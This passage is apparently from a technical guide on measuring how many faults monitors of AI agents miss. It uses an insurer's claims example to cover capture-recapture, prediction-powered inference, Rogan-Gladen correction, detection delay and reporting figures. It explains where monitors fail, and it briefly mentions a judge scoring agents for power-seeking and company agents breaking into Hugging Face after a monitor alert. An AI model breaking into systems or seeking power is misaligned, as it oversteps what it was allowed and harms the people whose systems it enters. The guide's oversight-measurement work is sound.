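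The estimate leaves out faults that neither detector can find, so it wouldn't change if a bad address table had made another 100 claims wrong. It also leaves out faults that reviewers fail to recognise. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports has the same weakness. If the monitor flags everything that employees report, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed faults.

Two language-model monitors may be especially likely to catch the same faults. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges' verdicts were related even among agent runs of similar length and outcome. Pairing detectors that use very different evidence can cause the opposite error and make the estimate too high, so the best pair for finding faults is not necessarily the best for counting them. If the overlap were only 10 faults, the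 estimate would be 300.

### Correcting automated labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated labels with a few human ones. The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A model labels all the records, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two sets of labels in that sample corrects the model's average:

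estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) × Σ (f(X_i) − Y_i)

Here f is the model's label, 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the N records without human labels, and the second covers the n records with human labels Y. The second term is the average amount by which the model overcounts faults.

Suppose a bad release of the claims model has wrongly refused thousands of customers. Out of 200,000 refusals, a language-model monitor labels 12,000, or 6%, as wrong. People then check 1,000 random refusals:

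| | People: wrong refusal | People: sound refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor: wrong refusal** | 46 | 15 |
| **Monitor: sound refusal** | 6 | 933 |

The monitor counted 61 wrong refusals in the sample and people counted 52, so it overcounted by 0.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 6% − 0.9% = 5.1%, or about 10,200 wrong refusals. If reviewers had already confirmed 1,500 of them from alerts, about 8,700 would remain to be found.

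The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N)

which gives ±0.9 points. The human labels alone would give 5.2% ± 1.4 points, and the insurer would need about 2,300 of them to match the corrected estimate.

The gain depends on the monitor agreeing with people. If it had wrongly flagged 41 sound refusals in the sample and missed 11 wrong ones, the margin would be 1.4 points again. With a worse monitor, the margin can be wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the automated labels by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The software chooses λ according to how useful the automated labels are.

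Neither version solves the problem that the insurer's ordinary faults are rare. Suppose the monitor flags 0.2% of all claims, and a random sample of 1,000 contains three false alerts and no faults. The estimated fault rate is then 0.2% − 0.3%, or −0.1%, which is impossible. For faults this rare, the insurer would do better to audit flagged and high-scoring records at higher rates and weight the results.

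An older alternative, the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the monitor's estimated error rates:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

It also gives 5.1% in this example. *SysAdmin* (2026) applies it to a language-model judge's verdicts on whether agents sought power during test runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples, and they also found it less biased in simulations. The older formula fails completely for a monitor like the food-ordering company's gate, which raised no flags and so left nothing to correct.

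A judge's error rates measured on one agent, or on short runs, may not apply to other agents or longer runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in short runs, but only 18% to 48% in long ones. In their own partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same judge error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points. Human audits of a random sample of each agent's runs, combined with a method closely related to prediction-powered inference, kept the bias below 0.3 points. An insurer that calibrated its monitor on seven-step windscreen claims would therefore need new human labels for sixty-step runs, and probably for each new version of the agent.

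An ordinary 95% interval also becomes unreliable if the insurer keeps recalculating it and stops once the number looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after each of 3,000 runs. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

### Time to detection and harm before detection

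Two detectors with the same recall can differ greatly in how much damage they prevent if one finds faults sooner. Time to detection, the time from a fault to its discovery, looks shorter than it is when averaged only over discovered faults, because the average leaves out faults that nobody has found. Suppose reviewers find 60 of a day's faults immediately, appeals reveal another ten within 30 days, and the audit implies that 32 remain. The median time to detection for the 70 discovered faults is under a day, but the insurer finds only 59% of the estimated 102 faults within a day and 69% within 30 days.

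Researchers often measure an agent monitor's speed by how much of the run has passed when it raises an alarm. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its warning score typically crosses the alarm threshold within the first 3% to 13% of a run for two Gemini models, while other measures often take 25% to 60% of the run. An early alarm isn't evidence of a good monitor if it goes off for almost every run. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) raises its alarm 32% of the way through coding runs on average, with an F1 of 0.904. But 84.3% of those runs fail, so flagging every run at the start would give a higher F1 of 0.914.

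A share of the run also says little about harm. An alarm 32% of the way through a sixty-step claim comes at about step 19, which is too late if the agent paid at step 10. For a fault that keeps recurring, a rough measure is

harm before correction = faults per day × days until correction × average loss

The flood-plain mistake caused 60 wrong denials a day. If each cost a customer €600, 300 customers would have lost a total of €180,000 if the table was corrected after five days, and 3,000 customers would have lost €1.8 million if it was corrected after 50. The delay should be measured up to the time someone corrects the fault, because an alert alone doesn't prevent harm. For example, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its first alert two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

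### The minimum set of figures

An operator should report at least the following, with the period and system version they cover:

| Figure | The insurer's example |
|---|---|
| Decisions made, and the share that the detector read | 1,000,000 a day; 100% |
| Alerts raised, and the share that people reviewed | 2,000 a day; 100% |
| Confirmed faults and precision | 60 a day; 3% |
| Unflagged records audited, how the operator chose them, and faults found | 100,000 over 100 days; 15% from just below the threshold; 57 faults |
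| Estimated missed faults, with a 95% interval | 42 a day (28 to 96) |
| Estimated recall, with a 95% interval | 59% (38% to 68%) |
| Recall on planted faults, by kind | Wrong amounts 96%; misread policies 24% |
| Share of all estimated faults found within a day and within 30 days | 59%; 69% |
| Harm before correction, for each major fault | Flood-plain mistake, corrected after five days: 300 customers, €180,000 |

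The operator should also state how often reviewers recognise a fault when they open a faulty record, since the estimates of missed faults and recall in this section assume that they always do. If the operator has not audited any unflagged records, it should report recall as unknown rather than use the result from planted faults instead.
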